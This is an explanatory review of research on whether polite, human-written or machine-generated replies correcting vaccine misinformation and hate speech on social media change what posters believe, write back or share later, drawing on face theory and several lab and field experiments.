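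One tweet in this collection, invented by a language model, comes from a person who has lost a relative to vaccine complications and is furious that manufacturers have "zero liability". The reply, also written by a language model, begins "I can't even begin to imagine the pain your loss has caused you" and explains that the manufacturers' immunity is only partial. That sympathy would be kind from a friend, but nobody has tested how a bereaved stranger would take it from a program.

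Russo and colleagues trained smaller models on this material and asked three people to rank their replies. The judges liked some empathy but reacted badly to "over-empathising", and they thought long replies full of facts were less effective. For emotional tweets, a model trained on ordinary social media style got the best average rank, narrowly ahead of the one trained on emotional replies. With only three judges, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a program that simply maximised a warmth score would write replies that were too warm.

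*Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts replies to how well the reader understands health information. It retrieves material at a low, medium or high level of difficulty and is trained with rewards for readability and for matching users' preferences. Here too, replies became politer without becoming more accurate. In one comparison for readers with low health literacy, the system scored 0.73 for politeness and 0.61 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.50 and 0.63 for a system that only retrieved evidence. A reply on X also has many readers, and a level that suits the poster may not suit the others.

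A simpler approach is to skip the training and ask a capable model for a reply. Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, told GPT-4o-mini to "Generate a strong counter-argument for the tweet". In a second version, they listed the worries the tweet expressed, such as side effects or drug companies' profits, and they concluded that this produced better replies. Neither version asked for politeness. They then trained smaller models on GPT-4o-mini's output, where He and colleagues had used replies written by students.

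### Machine replies next to human ones

There is little evidence on how automated replies to misinformation differ from what people write. In a pilot study, Dhanuka and colleagues asked two people of "average expertise" to answer 40 anti-vaccine tweets and gave the same tweets to four language models. The researchers judged the models' replies more thorough and consistent, and found that even the small models were frequently more accurate than the two writers, but they did not compare tone.

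Two larger comparisons concern replies to abuse and hate speech, not to misinformation. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles, each with a human reply, and had several models answer the same comments. Raters sorted the human and GPT-4 replies by strategy. Hostile language was the main strategy in 16.0% of human replies and 6.9% of GPT-4's, while a positive tone was the main strategy in 12.9% of human replies and 20.2% of GPT-4's. People used humour or sarcasm about twice as often as GPT-4 and asked questions nearly three times as often. GPT-4's replies were longer, at 46 words against 19.

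The machine replies were also less varied. On a scale of variety from 0 to 1, the human replies scored 0.90 and GPT-4's scored 0.624. GPT-4's score was about 31% lower, though Lin and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of diversity "by 69%", which is the ratio of the two scores. Asked to answer a comment accusing the Biden family of taking money from China, one model wrote "let's remember that we are all Americans at the end of the day", which could be a reply to almost any political argument.

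Showing GPT-4 some human replies and naming a strategy raised its variety score to 0.779. It also raised its toxicity score from 0.039 to 0.058, still well below the 0.13 of the human replies. Some of the variety in the human replies apparently comes from different kinds of rudeness.

Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, found a similar trade-off between politeness and relevance to the post. They compared about 29,000 human replies to hate speech on Reddit with about 54,000 replies from Llama 2. Llama 2's replies were slightly politer, averaging 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 7 against 2.14 for the human ones. Annotators also scored a sample from 1 to 5 for specificity, or how closely a reply dealt with the post above it. The politest of four ways of using Llama 2 had a median of 1.5, and many of its replies were interchangeable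 appeals to "inclusivity, empathy, and respect". Replies by ordinary Reddit users often scored 4 or 5, but those by paid crowd workers had a median of 2.5 because many workers used stock sentences. The students who wrote replies for He and colleagues were also writing on request, up to 50 replies at a time, which may help to explain how formulaic MisinfoCorrect sounds.

One version of Llama 2, trained directly on human replies, wrote specific replies that were hard to tell from a person's. Two research assistants could tell the other three versions' replies from human ones almost every time, but did little better than guessing with this version. Its politeness varied widely, and it learned some rudeness from the human replies.

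All the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may write more specific and varied replies. But *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), which introduces a collection of exchanges about hate and misinformation, lists generic and repetitive replies as a known failing of language models that answer hate speech. A program trained to be polite can therefore write replies close to the templates that He and colleagues rejected.

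### Who judged the replies

| Generator | How the researchers tested its replies |
|---|---|
| MisinfoCorrect, He and colleagues | The classifiers that supplied the rewards, and 10 people choosing between pairs |
| Models trained on emotional replies, Russo and colleagues | Similarity to the edited replies, and three people ranking them |
| RARG, *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* | Classifiers and a relevance model, with no human judges |
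| MisMitiFact, Xu and colleagues | Scores from GPT-4o-mini |
| Literacy-matched replies, *Speaking at the Right Level* | Scores for politeness, readability, accuracy and user preference |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, Dhanuka and colleagues | Scores from language models, and four people choosing between pairs |

None of these tests measured how real people responded to a generated reply under their own posts. The claim that such replies are less likely to start arguments therefore rests on scores for wording and on the opinions of people who were not being corrected.

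Two of the studies came a little closer to the poster's point of view. Lin and colleagues asked raters to imagine that they had written the offensive comment, and 77.4% said the machine's reply would convince them more easily than the human one. But people who have just posted something in anger may be less reasonable than paid raters imagining that they had. Dhanuka and colleagues made sure that two of their four raters were hesitant about vaccines. The researchers asked these two which reply dealt better with the concerns in other people's tweets, but didn't ask whether they would have answered back.

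## What the tone of a correction changes

A courteous reply can still embarrass the person it answers, and linguists had an explanation for this long before social media. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) studied English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico, and found that speakers of all three soften awkward remarks in very similar ways. They explained the similarity with the idea of face, the standing a person claims in front of others. The sociologist Erving Goffman had defined face in 1967 as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" (quoted in Warchal).

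Brown and Levinson divide face into two wants. Positive face is the want to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the want to be left alone to act as one chooses. They call a remark that goes against either want a face-threatening act. Contradicting someone threatens their positive face, as do criticism, ridicule and insults. Telling someone what to do threatens their negative face.

MisinfoCorrect and RARG ended replies with "Please stop this misinformation", which gives the poster an order and describes what they wrote as misinformation. "Please" softens the order but not the accusation.

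The theory also suggests why a poster might argue instead of conceding. Admitting a mistake damages the poster's positive face. In a private conversation, only the corrector would see the admission, but under a post on X, the poster's followers can see it too.

Brown and Levinson put the weight of a face threat as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*,

where *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how serious their culture considers that kind of act. Nobody can measure these in units. The formula means only that each of the three makes a remark more threatening, and that people soften a remark more as the threat grows. On X the corrector and the poster are usually strangers, so *D* is large. The Americans whom King and colleagues surveyed seem to have sensed this, since they were more willing to correct someone close to them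 than a stranger.

### One correction in four wordings

A speaker making a face-threatening remark can say it bluntly, soften it by attending to the hearer's positive or negative face, or hint. *Social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton text for language teachers, gives the example of someone who has no money for the bus. They can say "Give me some money!", begin with "Be a pal" or "I'm sorry to trouble you", or remark that they are out of cash and hope that somebody offers.

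A corrector has the same options. Here are four invented replies to the tweet "It's not a vaccine, it's gene therapy", a blunt one and three softer versions of it.

| Strategy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Blunt | That's wrong. The vaccine isn't gene therapy and it can't change your DNA. |
| Positive politeness | You're right to ask what goes into your body, and I had the same worry. But the vaccine isn't gene therapy and it can't change your DNA. |
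| Negative politeness | Sorry to jump in, and feel free to ignore me, but I think this may be a mix-up. As far as I know, the vaccine isn't gene therapy. |
| Hint | I keep wondering how mRNA could change DNA if it never gets into the cell nucleus. |

The positive version contradicts the tweet as firmly as the blunt one does, but is polite in that it reassures the poster. The negative version apologises for intruding and weakens the claim with phrases that linguists call hedges, such as "I think", "may be" and "as far as I know". *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) describes hedges as markers that weaken an utterance so that the speaker can disagree or criticise without causing conflict.

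Hedging makes a correction less informative to bystanders, who learn that one stranger isn't sure about another. Hinting is worse, because a speaker who hints "cannot be held to a particular intent", as the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) puts it, so a bystander might mistake the reply for a real question or even for agreement. A hint is barely a correction, since it never tells the poster that the claim is false. A similar trade-off appeared when He and colleagues rewarded MisinfoCorrect for politeness alone and it began to reject false claims less clearly.

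Researchers have tested reassurance and hedging separately, comparing each with plain contradiction or insults. The results depend on whom they asked and what they measured.

### What bystanders believe

*Do the right thing* (Bode, Vraga and Tully, 2020) describes a September 2018 experiment in which 610 people saw a simulated Twitter feed of six posts. They were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The third post was a meme with a character from *The Matrix*, claiming that pasteurising milk "kills the nutrients in raw milk". One group saw the meme without a correction. Three other groups also saw two users correct it, with links to US health agencies.

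The three sets of corrections gave the same facts in neutral, affirming and uncivil tones. The first neutral reply began "This isn't true." The first affirming reply used positive politeness, beginning "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true". The first uncivil reply began "Oh come on, don't be stupid", and the second explained that pasteurisation protects people, "even idiots like you", from bacteria.

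Participants then rated their beliefs and the incivility of the posts on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages, where higher numbers mean stronger false beliefs or more incivility.

| What participants saw | Raw milk is more nutritious | Raw milk is safe | Incivility of the corrections | Incivility of the original post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meme only | 4.22 | 3.02 | – | 3.05 |
| Neutral corrections | 3.11 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.23 |
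| Affirming corrections | 3.31 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Uncivil corrections | 3.15 | 2.74 | 4.08 | 3.55 |

Bode and colleagues found that all three kinds of correction lowered belief in the nutrition claim by about one point, with no significant difference between the tones. The uncivil corrections did slightly better than the affirming ones. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but not a large one.

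The study's design favored the corrections. The two people making them agreed with each other and cited official sources, and few participants probably cared much about raw milk. Bode and colleagues note that incivility might do more damage on emotional or partisan subjects. The insults were also mild for Twitter, and participants rated the uncivil corrections close to the middle of the scale.

Bystanders noticed the rudeness, and it also affected how they saw the poster. Every group saw the same meme, but people who saw someone call the poster an idiot rated the meme itself as less civil (3.55, against 3.05 with no corrections). They apparently saw a quarrel and held both sides responsible. Bode and colleagues advise people to correct misinformation in whatever tone they find comfortable. That is reasonable advice for reducing false beliefs, but it doesn't account for how the tone affects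 the thread afterwards.

An American experiment with 873 people tested more political subjects. Participants read a Facebook post of a news story about health care or DACA, a programme for immigrants who came to the United States as children. Comments underneath corrected misinformation, either civilly or rudely. Readers thought worse of rude corrections and the people who wrote them, but found the news story no less credible. In some cases rude corrections also increased readers' dislike of the opposing political side. When the rude comment carried Facebook's "angry" reaction, this dislike fell instead, perhaps because readers took the reaction as a sign that others disapproved of the rudeness.

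That experiment also shows how hard it is to define a rude correction. The researchers wrote civil and uncivil comments and asked people to rate them in advance, but the raters saw no significant difference between the two in the first two rounds. The researchers had to rewrite the comments before readers could reliably tell them apart. If readers disagree about what is rude, any toxicity score will not match some readers' judgments.

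In a related experiment with 416 people, participants found civil comments more credible than uncivil ones, whether the comments corrected a news story's misinformation or repeated it. This is compatible with the raw-milk result, because readers can think less of someone for being rude and still accept that pasteurisation doesn't harm nutrients, particularly when that person links to a health agency.

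### What the corrected person believes

*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) tested corrections on people who had said they would share false headlines, and who therefore had more reason than bystanders to feel embarrassed. The researchers showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 headlines that had actually circulated, half of them false, and asked after each one whether they would share it publicly. As soon as someone chose to share a false headline, they saw a correction from a fictional user, which happened to 1,589 people (71%).

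Half of the participants read a direct correction, "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The other half read a hedged one, "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both versions then cited the fact-checking site Snopes and either simply stated that the headline was false or gave a slightly longer explanation of where it came from.

Participants found the hedged correction more polite and less aggressive, and they thought a little better of its author. But hedging had no significant effect on the share who said they would reply, which was just over a third. The researchers asked everyone to write a reply, including the people who said they wouldn't have sent one, and 819 other people rated the replies. The raters didn't see 320 replies that were blank or said only "nothing", which automatically got the lowest score in every category. Hedging had no significant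 effect on the ratings of how far the replies accepted the correction, how far they resisted it, or how negative they were.

After the correction, participants said the article seemed somewhat less accurate, averaging 3.54 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant "much less accurate". Hedging again had no clear effect. Participants' own traits predicted acceptance most strongly. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, or on a questionnaire about openness to other opinions, accepted corrections more readily, whatever the wording.

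Martel and colleagues caution that many of their estimates were imprecise, and that failing to find an effect does not show there is none. Participants also only imagined sharing the headline and knew the corrector was fictional, so they did not risk losing face in front of followers.

The experiment also compared only two civil corrections, which differed in how certain they sounded ("I'm not sure" and "definitely not true"). It therefore tested whether making a civil correction gentler helps. It gives little idea of what happens when a corrector calls the poster a liar, as the person who answered the gene-therapy tweet did.

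### What people write back

The best evidence on insults comes from an experiment about political opinions, not misinformation. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) reports the experiment, which ran at the University of Copenhagen in July and August 2023 with supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain.

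Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position and reasons, as if for a social media post. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument to that particular post, which appeared to come from another user. The researchers varied the counterargument in four ways, at random and independently of one another:

- *Tone*: it disagreed strongly but respectfully, with phrases such as "with respect", or it ridiculed the position, with phrases such as "Oh brilliant!" or "Utter nonsense".
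- *Justification*: it offered factual evidence, or it expressed feelings such as anger or sadness that anyone could believe this.
- *Compromise*: it was open to further discussion, or it called compromise unlikely.
- *Party*: its author claimed to support the participant's party, claimed to support the opposing party, or mentioned no party.

The model wrote the sentences for each part separately, so that a respectful counterargument would not also contain better evidence. Participants then wrote a reply, and three people coded the 3,303 replies by hand. A reply counted as high-quality if it avoided disrespect and partisan attacks and either gave a properly reasoned justification or showed willingness to compromise.

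A respectful tone raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, more than any other change. Evidence added six points, openness to compromise five, and leaving out party labels four to five. The researchers estimated that 47% of replies would be high-quality with all four changes, compared with 24% with none. Among people who had actually received those combinations, about 150 in each group, the figures were 47% with all four and 29% with none.

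People also tended to answer the other user the way they had been addressed. Ridicule made a disrespectful reply more likely. Evidence and openness to compromise made one less likely, and improved replies about as much when the counterargument was rude as when it was respectful. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) likewise traces toxic comments on Facebook partly to the incivility that commenters see. It attributes the rest to self-selection, since people who choose to comment differ from those who don't. Everyone in the Copenhagen experiment had to write something, so it included people who would have scrolled past on X.

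None of the changes in wording affected how strongly participants held their position or how certain they were of it. But respectful and evidence-based counterarguments did lead them to answer more politely and made them more willing to accept that opponents might have valid reasons and weren't stupid.

The apparent conflict with the raw-milk experiment therefore comes from measuring different things. People's beliefs after a correction seem to depend mostly on the facts and the source, while their replies depend more on how they see the person who contradicted them. In the Copenhagen experiment, ridicule led participants to rate the other user as less constructive, more extreme and less well informed. Participants who saw the other user as disrespectful were less likely to write a high-quality reply.

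Martel and colleagues, however, did look at replies and found no effect of tone. The most likely explanation is that they compared two civil corrections, while the Copenhagen researchers compared respect with mockery. Avoiding insults may matter much more than adding warmth or hedges to an already civil reply. Participants in the raw-milk study didn't even see the affirming corrections as more civil than the neutral ones. The Copenhagen experiment can't confirm this explanation because it had no neutral tone to show whether respect helped or ridicule hurt.

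If this reading is right, a reply generator would help most by replacing rude replies, which made up 38% of those He and colleagues coded, and much less by replacing neutral ones, which made up 55%.

The results support the premise that a polite correction is less likely than a rude one to set off a hostile exchange, but the effect on X could be much smaller than in the experiment. In *Corrective or Backfire*, only 13.6% of corrections got any answer. If polite and rude corrections were answered at that same rate, and a respectful tone cut the share of rude answers by a hypothetical ten percentage points, it would prevent between one and two rude answers per 100 corrections. The benefit would be larger if rude corrections attract more answers than polite ones, as they may well do. The coders also counted sarcasm as disrespect, so some of the replies they marked would not be personal attacks.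 The experiment ended after one reply, so it did not measure whether an argument followed.

Politeness wasn't the only thing that improved replies, and programs may overvalue it. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 600 people from India and the United States judged and wrote comments for threads about Islamophobia and homophobia. A language model that judged the same material was more likely than the participants to treat politeness as the mark of a constructive comment. A program trained on such a model's judgements could learn to be polite at the expense of qualities that readers value more.

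Newer work suggests that listening may achieve more than polite phrases. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat live about politics with a chatbot. When the chatbot was receptive and showed that it had taken in what the person said, participants became less hostile towards people on the other side and more willing to talk to them. This resembles positive politeness but goes further than a sympathetic opening line. However, these conversations were private and lasted several turns, while a corrective reply on X is usually a single public message to someone who didn't ask for it.

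### Polite corrections in real threads

*Corrective or Backfire* examined 55,549 answers to corrections of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter. GPT-4 classified 43% of them as siding with the false tweet, 37% as siding with the correction, and 20% as taking no clear side.

The researchers then classified the corrections by the answers they received. They called a correction "corrective" if at least one person sided with it and nobody sided with the false tweet, and "backfire" if the reverse was true. There were 13,482 corrective replies and 11,893 backfire replies. Most of the others drew only neutral answers, and 2,385 drew answers supporting each side.

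The labels "corrective" and "backfire" can be misleading because anyone could answer a correction, not just the poster. If a friend of the corrector wrote "You are right", the correction counted as corrective, even though nobody had changed their mind. It counted as backfire if a committed opponent of vaccines repeated the gene-therapy claim, even though that person had believed the claim all along. Such a reply is disagreement, not belief backfire or behavioural backfire.

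Corrective replies scored 4.7% higher on politeness than backfire replies and 8.6% lower on negative sentiment. They also linked to fact-checks or credible sources more often. The politeness score was a count of polite expressions, so a reply could score well by including "please" and "thank you".

More surprisingly, backfire replies rejected the false claim more explicitly than corrective replies did. The difference was modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the backfire reply would be the more explicit one in about 56% of random pairs with one reply of each kind. Brown and Levinson would expect this difference, since an open contradiction threatens face even when its wording is clean. The finding also matters for reply generators, because MisinfoCorrect's training rewarded explicit rejection.

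The researchers sorted a sample of the answers by what each writer was mainly doing. Among those who sided with the false tweet, about half offered supposed evidence or a personal story, such as a grandfather who died after his vaccination. Only 7% mainly refuted or insulted the corrector, a category that included both "You are completely wrong" and "You are such a fool to think in this way". The share of answers containing an insult is probably higher, because an answer that combined a story with an insult could have gone into the evidence category.

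Politeness may not have caused the friendlier answers. People write ruder corrections in heated threads, as Ma and colleagues' findings suggest, and those threads also attract people who will fight any correction. Suppose that tone makes no difference, and take 100 answered corrections from calm threads and 100 from heated ones. In the calm threads, 60 corrections are polite, and 60% of all corrections, polite or not, get a supportive answer. In the heated threads, 20 are polite, and 40% of all corrections, polite or not, get a supportive answer. Overall, 44 of the 80 polite corrections get support (55%), compared with 56 of the 120 others (47%). Polite corrections get more support in this example only because more of them are in calm threads.

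The accounts behind corrective replies were also more often verified (2.1%) than those behind backfire replies (0.9%). A doctor with a verified account may write more politely than an angry stranger and also have more supporters among the readers.

The researchers could have removed part of the problem by comparing corrections of the same tweet, since the data included nearly six for each false tweet. That would have held the post constant, but not the corrector or the timing. Random assignment controls for all three, which is why the Copenhagen result is stronger evidence about tone despite its artificial setting. Researchers have also sent polite corrections to real posters on Twitter, which tests courtesy in front of the posters' followers.

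Georgia Tech, where the researchers work, claimed more in its press release than the data support. It said that users who reply politely and with strong evidence "are more likely to encourage others to disbelieve" the misinformation, and that a tool could show people whether their reply would change minds or backfire.

The tool exists as a classifier, with an F1 score of 0.816 on the three categories of corrective, backfire and neutral. But its inputs included the likes, retweets and replies that each correction had already received, which someone drafting a correction doesn't have yet. The number of replies is also closely tied to the outcome, since backfire corrections received more on average (1.75, against 1.36). A drafting tool would have to predict the reaction from the wording, the thread and the corrector's account alone, and the researchers don't report how well the classifier does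 that.

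## What corrected users did next in field experiments

*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known field experiment on what social media users do after a stranger publicly corrects them. After polite corrections, users shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content.

### Polite replies to 2,000 Twitter users

The researchers looked for people who had tweeted links to any of 11 political articles that Snopes had rated false. One article claimed that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country. Another claimed that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. They excluded accounts with large followings and picked 2,000 of the remaining users, about three-quarters of them conservative.

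*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) describes the accounts that sent the replies. It almost certainly draws on the same experiment, since the numbers of users, articles and replies all match. The researchers created 12 automated accounts with American men's names, six posing as Democrats and six as Republicans. The accounts were about three months old, had 1,000 purchased followers, and regularly retweeted politicians and news outlets from their own side. The day before sending the corrections, the accounts also followed a random half of the users and liked three of each user's tweets.

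The replies were gentle. A typical one said the article "might not be true" and linked to Snopes. Martel, Mosleh and Rand had tested similar hedged wording in their survey. The accounts chose from 12 prepared versions and did not use a language model.

The researchers meant to correct all 2,000 users, so they had no group that would never receive a correction. They randomly chose the day on which each user would get one, so they could compare users who had just been corrected with users assigned to other days. The Senate acquitted Trump in his first impeachment trial on 5 February 2020, during the experiment, and many people's retweets may have become more partisan that day. But that would have affected both groups, so it would not look like an effect of the corrections.

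According to 1Cademy's student notes on *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, the corrections were sent over 14 days from 30 January. Twitter suspended the accounts sending them after 1,586 corrections, about 1,450 of which were delivered.

*Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, from MIT News, reports that in the 24 hours after a correction, the quality of the news sources that users retweeted fell by roughly 1%, and their retweets became over 1% more partisan and about 3% more toxic. These changes are small. A 3% increase would raise an average toxicity score of 0.200 to 0.206, which no reader would notice. Retweets also pass on someone else's words, so the users did not necessarily insult anyone themselves.

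The tweets that users wrote themselves did not change significantly. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since users' own tweets contained 9,289 links with quality scores and their retweets contained 7,215, according to student notes by Chen (2021).

### Distraction or anger

David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that attention explained the difference between tweets and retweets. People spend some time writing a tweet but very little retweeting one, so a distraction should affect their retweets more. He thought a correction might have made people think about social matters, such as their own embarrassment, instead of accuracy. In an earlier study, he and other colleagues had found that neutral reminders about accuracy improved what people shared, but those reminders didn't challenge anyone in public.

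The effects were slightly larger when the corrector seemed to belong to the user's own party, which is evidence against partisan anger as the cause. However, the researchers inferred the role of attention from the pattern of retweets rather than observing it directly. Annoyed users might also retweet angry posts because that is the quickest way to vent, which would produce much the same pattern.

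The result shows that politeness does not reliably prevent behavioural backfire. Politeness may still help, since rude corrections might have done more harm, but the researchers sent none for comparison. They also sent no neutral messages, so part of the effect may come simply from being contacted by a stranger.

The corrections also came unusually late, about 81 days after the original tweets according to the 1Cademy notes. A stranger who answers a tweet that old may seem to be searching through someone's history, which could be more unsettling than an ordinary reply. But few bystanders would still be reading the thread, so the poster had a smaller audience to be embarrassed in front of. A reply generator would normally answer a post while people were still reading it.

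Even so, the finding complicates the case for generated replies. The earlier formula counted only hostile exchanges in the thread, and most corrections get no answer. If a correction also makes the poster's later retweets slightly more toxic, every additional reply does a little harm, even when nobody writes back. If the generator only replaces rude replies, the effect on later retweets depends on whether polite corrections disturb posters less than rude ones, which this experiment cannot show.

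### Four weeks after a Community Note

Mosleh later worked on a much larger study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), which followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and four weeks after a correction. It compared people whose posts received a visible Community Note with people whose posts had a proposed note that X never displayed.

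On average, the notes barely changed how much people posted (an estimated −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.6%). They also did not significantly change the number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT model, or the number of toxic posts. People who received several corrections showed no sign of reacting more strongly over time. How much people went on to post also did not differ significantly depending on whether other users' fact-checking replies became more outraged around the time the note appeared.

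The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material reacted differently. They posted 10.2% more after their first note, and their estimated number of misleading posts rose by 8.3%. The second figure is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. These accounts seem to have posted more of everything, since the share of their posts that were misleading did not rise.

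Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, leaving out replies and reposts. Their result is consistent with the Twitter experiment, in which Mosleh and colleagues also found no significant effect on original tweets. Neither study shows whether the effect on retweets lasts longer than a day.

A Community Note is also a weaker provocation than a reply, because it doesn't name the person making the correction. Chuai and colleagues did not assign notes at random, so posts that got one may have differed in other ways from posts that didn't. The increase among the worst accounts is still a concern for anyone building a reply generator, because a program designed to find false posts would reply to those accounts most often.

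### Who responds to a stranger

In their 2025 paper, Martel and colleagues looked at which corrected Twitter users reacted to the correction itself, by answering, liking or retweeting it or by deleting the false tweet. Paid raters judged whether each answer accepted or resisted the correction.

Following users and liking three of their tweets the day before correcting them was the most effective way to get a reaction. Among users corrected by an account from their own party, this raised the share who reacted by 6.6 percentage points. The share who resisted the correction rose by 5.2 points. The share who reacted positively rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the friendly approach mainly produced resistance. Belonging to the same party made almost no difference when the account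 had not followed the user first.

When the account followed people from the other party before correcting them, about 18% of its corrections could not be delivered, compared with 4–6% in the other groups. The researchers think many of the users it could not reach had blocked it after it followed them.

A follow-up survey of 1,606 people suggests why being followed makes people respond. Participants imagined receiving a reply from a stranger, and some of them first saw that the stranger had followed them and liked their tweets. Those participants felt about 0.6 points more obliged to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect appeared whether the message corrected them or just recommended another story, so answering someone who has followed you seems to be a general rule of courtesy.

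Martel and colleagues see more responses as progress, because even a hostile answer could start a conversation in which someone changes their mind. The result is less encouraging for someone who wants fewer arguments. An automated account could easily follow people and like their posts before correcting them, and this might produce more objections as well as more conversations.

### Tailored and fixed replies to hate speech

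No published field experiment seems to have sent replies written by a language model to people who posted misinformation and then tracked what they did next. The closest experiments concern hate speech, where a reply usually criticises a person's attitude rather than a factual claim.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X in June and July 2024. They randomly divided the users into five groups. One group got no reply, and the other four got a single reply that varied in two ways:

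- *Source*: either Meta's Llama 3 wrote a reply to that particular post, or the researchers used one of five fixed messages.
- *Strategy*: the reply either appealed to empathy for the people under attack or warned of the consequences of such posts. The researchers illustrate the warning with "Such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation".

The researchers told Llama 3 to write two or three short sentences, explain why the post was harmful and avoid confrontational language. They posted all the replies from accounts that looked like ordinary people's, so users had no indication that a machine had written some of them. They then tracked the users for two weeks. The table gives the averages for each group.

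| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Fixed warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The tailored replies look bad in this table, particularly on toxicity, but many of the differences could be chance. Bär and colleagues tested the differences, adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour and account type. Compared with no reply, only two effects were significant at the 5% level. People who received tailored empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.0345), and people who received the fixed warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022). Fixed empathy also seemed to discourage deletion, but the effect narrowly missed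 significance (p = 0.055). No type of reply significantly changed toxicity compared with no reply.

Two other differences between tailored and fixed replies were significant. Tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points more than fixed empathy did (p = 0.048), and tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than fixed warnings (p = 0.032). The second difference arose mostly because fixed warnings reduced hateful posts, while people who received a tailored warning posted about as much hate as people who received no reply.

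The evidence that generated replies make people more hostile is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper reports 18 comparisons, four for each of the three outcomes against no reply and two for each between tailored and fixed messages. If the replies had no effect, about one of the 18 would be significant by chance. Four were significant, but none of these would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The deletion result also depends on few people. In groups of about 530 users each, there were roughly 38 deletions without a reply and 20 after tailored empathy.

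If the drop in deletions is real, a wish to save face could explain it. Deleting a post after a public appeal to empathy may look like admitting guilt, whereas someone who gets no reply can change their mind and delete it quietly. Bär and colleagues suggest instead that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, but the experiment did not test this.

The most successful reply in this experiment was a fixed one, which counts against He and colleagues' view that fixed replies are ineffective. A fixed message may work better against hate speech, where the corrector can point to a social norm, than against a false claim about a vaccine, where the reply has to address the claim itself. Even so, the experiment shows that tailoring a reply with a language model doesn't automatically make people react better.

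### Fewer likes and more replies in Poland

Another field experiment appears to show the opposite, that generated replies reduced the harm done by hateful posts. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to answer Polish tweets attacking refugees from Ukraine. The model could draw on 23 news articles and official pages that the researchers had checked. People reviewed all 1,282 replies before any went out and rejected 406, most often because the original tweet wasn't hateful. The researchers posted 753 replies in August and September 2023 and compared the results with 729 hateful tweets they left unanswered.

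Their main measure was the ratio of new likes to new views over six days. For tweets that started a thread and had at least 10 new views, it fell 23%, from 34.6 likes per 1,000 views to 26.6. The researchers conclude that generated replies reduce engagement with hateful tweets, but they found a significant drop in only one of the four sets of tweets they examined. Among thread-starting tweets with at least 100 new views, the drop was 8% and could easily be chance. When the hateful tweet was itself a reply, likes per view rose 8% among tweets with at least 10 new views and fell 16% among those with at least 100, but neither change was significant.

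The same tweets attracted many more replies. Excluding the program's own reply, the number of replies per view was 158% higher for thread-starting tweets with at least 10 new views, and 387% higher for hateful tweets that were replies. At 100 views the increases were 28% and 40%, and the evidence for them was weaker. The percentages are large partly because the counts are small. If a tweet has 20 views, one answer from its author amounts to 50 replies per 1,000 views, compared with an average of about 3 without the program.

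Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the extra replies came from the people who wrote the tweets or from people already following the topic. They did not classify the tone, so nobody knows how many were hostile. Replies with a link to a source also drew 24% more answers than those without, possibly because the program added links when the subject was more contentious. For someone worried about arguments, these figures matter more than the fall in likes, and they suggest that a generated reply often starts a conversation that would not otherwise have happened.

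### People who insult others

Researchers have also tested whether calm automated replies make hostile people calmer. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. A program detected personal insults and replied with one of 35 messages the researchers had written. Some were appreciative ("Thanks for your willingness to discuss opposing viewpoints"), while others apologised, scolded or used a humorous image. Nearly 3,000 people got a reply, and about 21,000 served as a comparison group.

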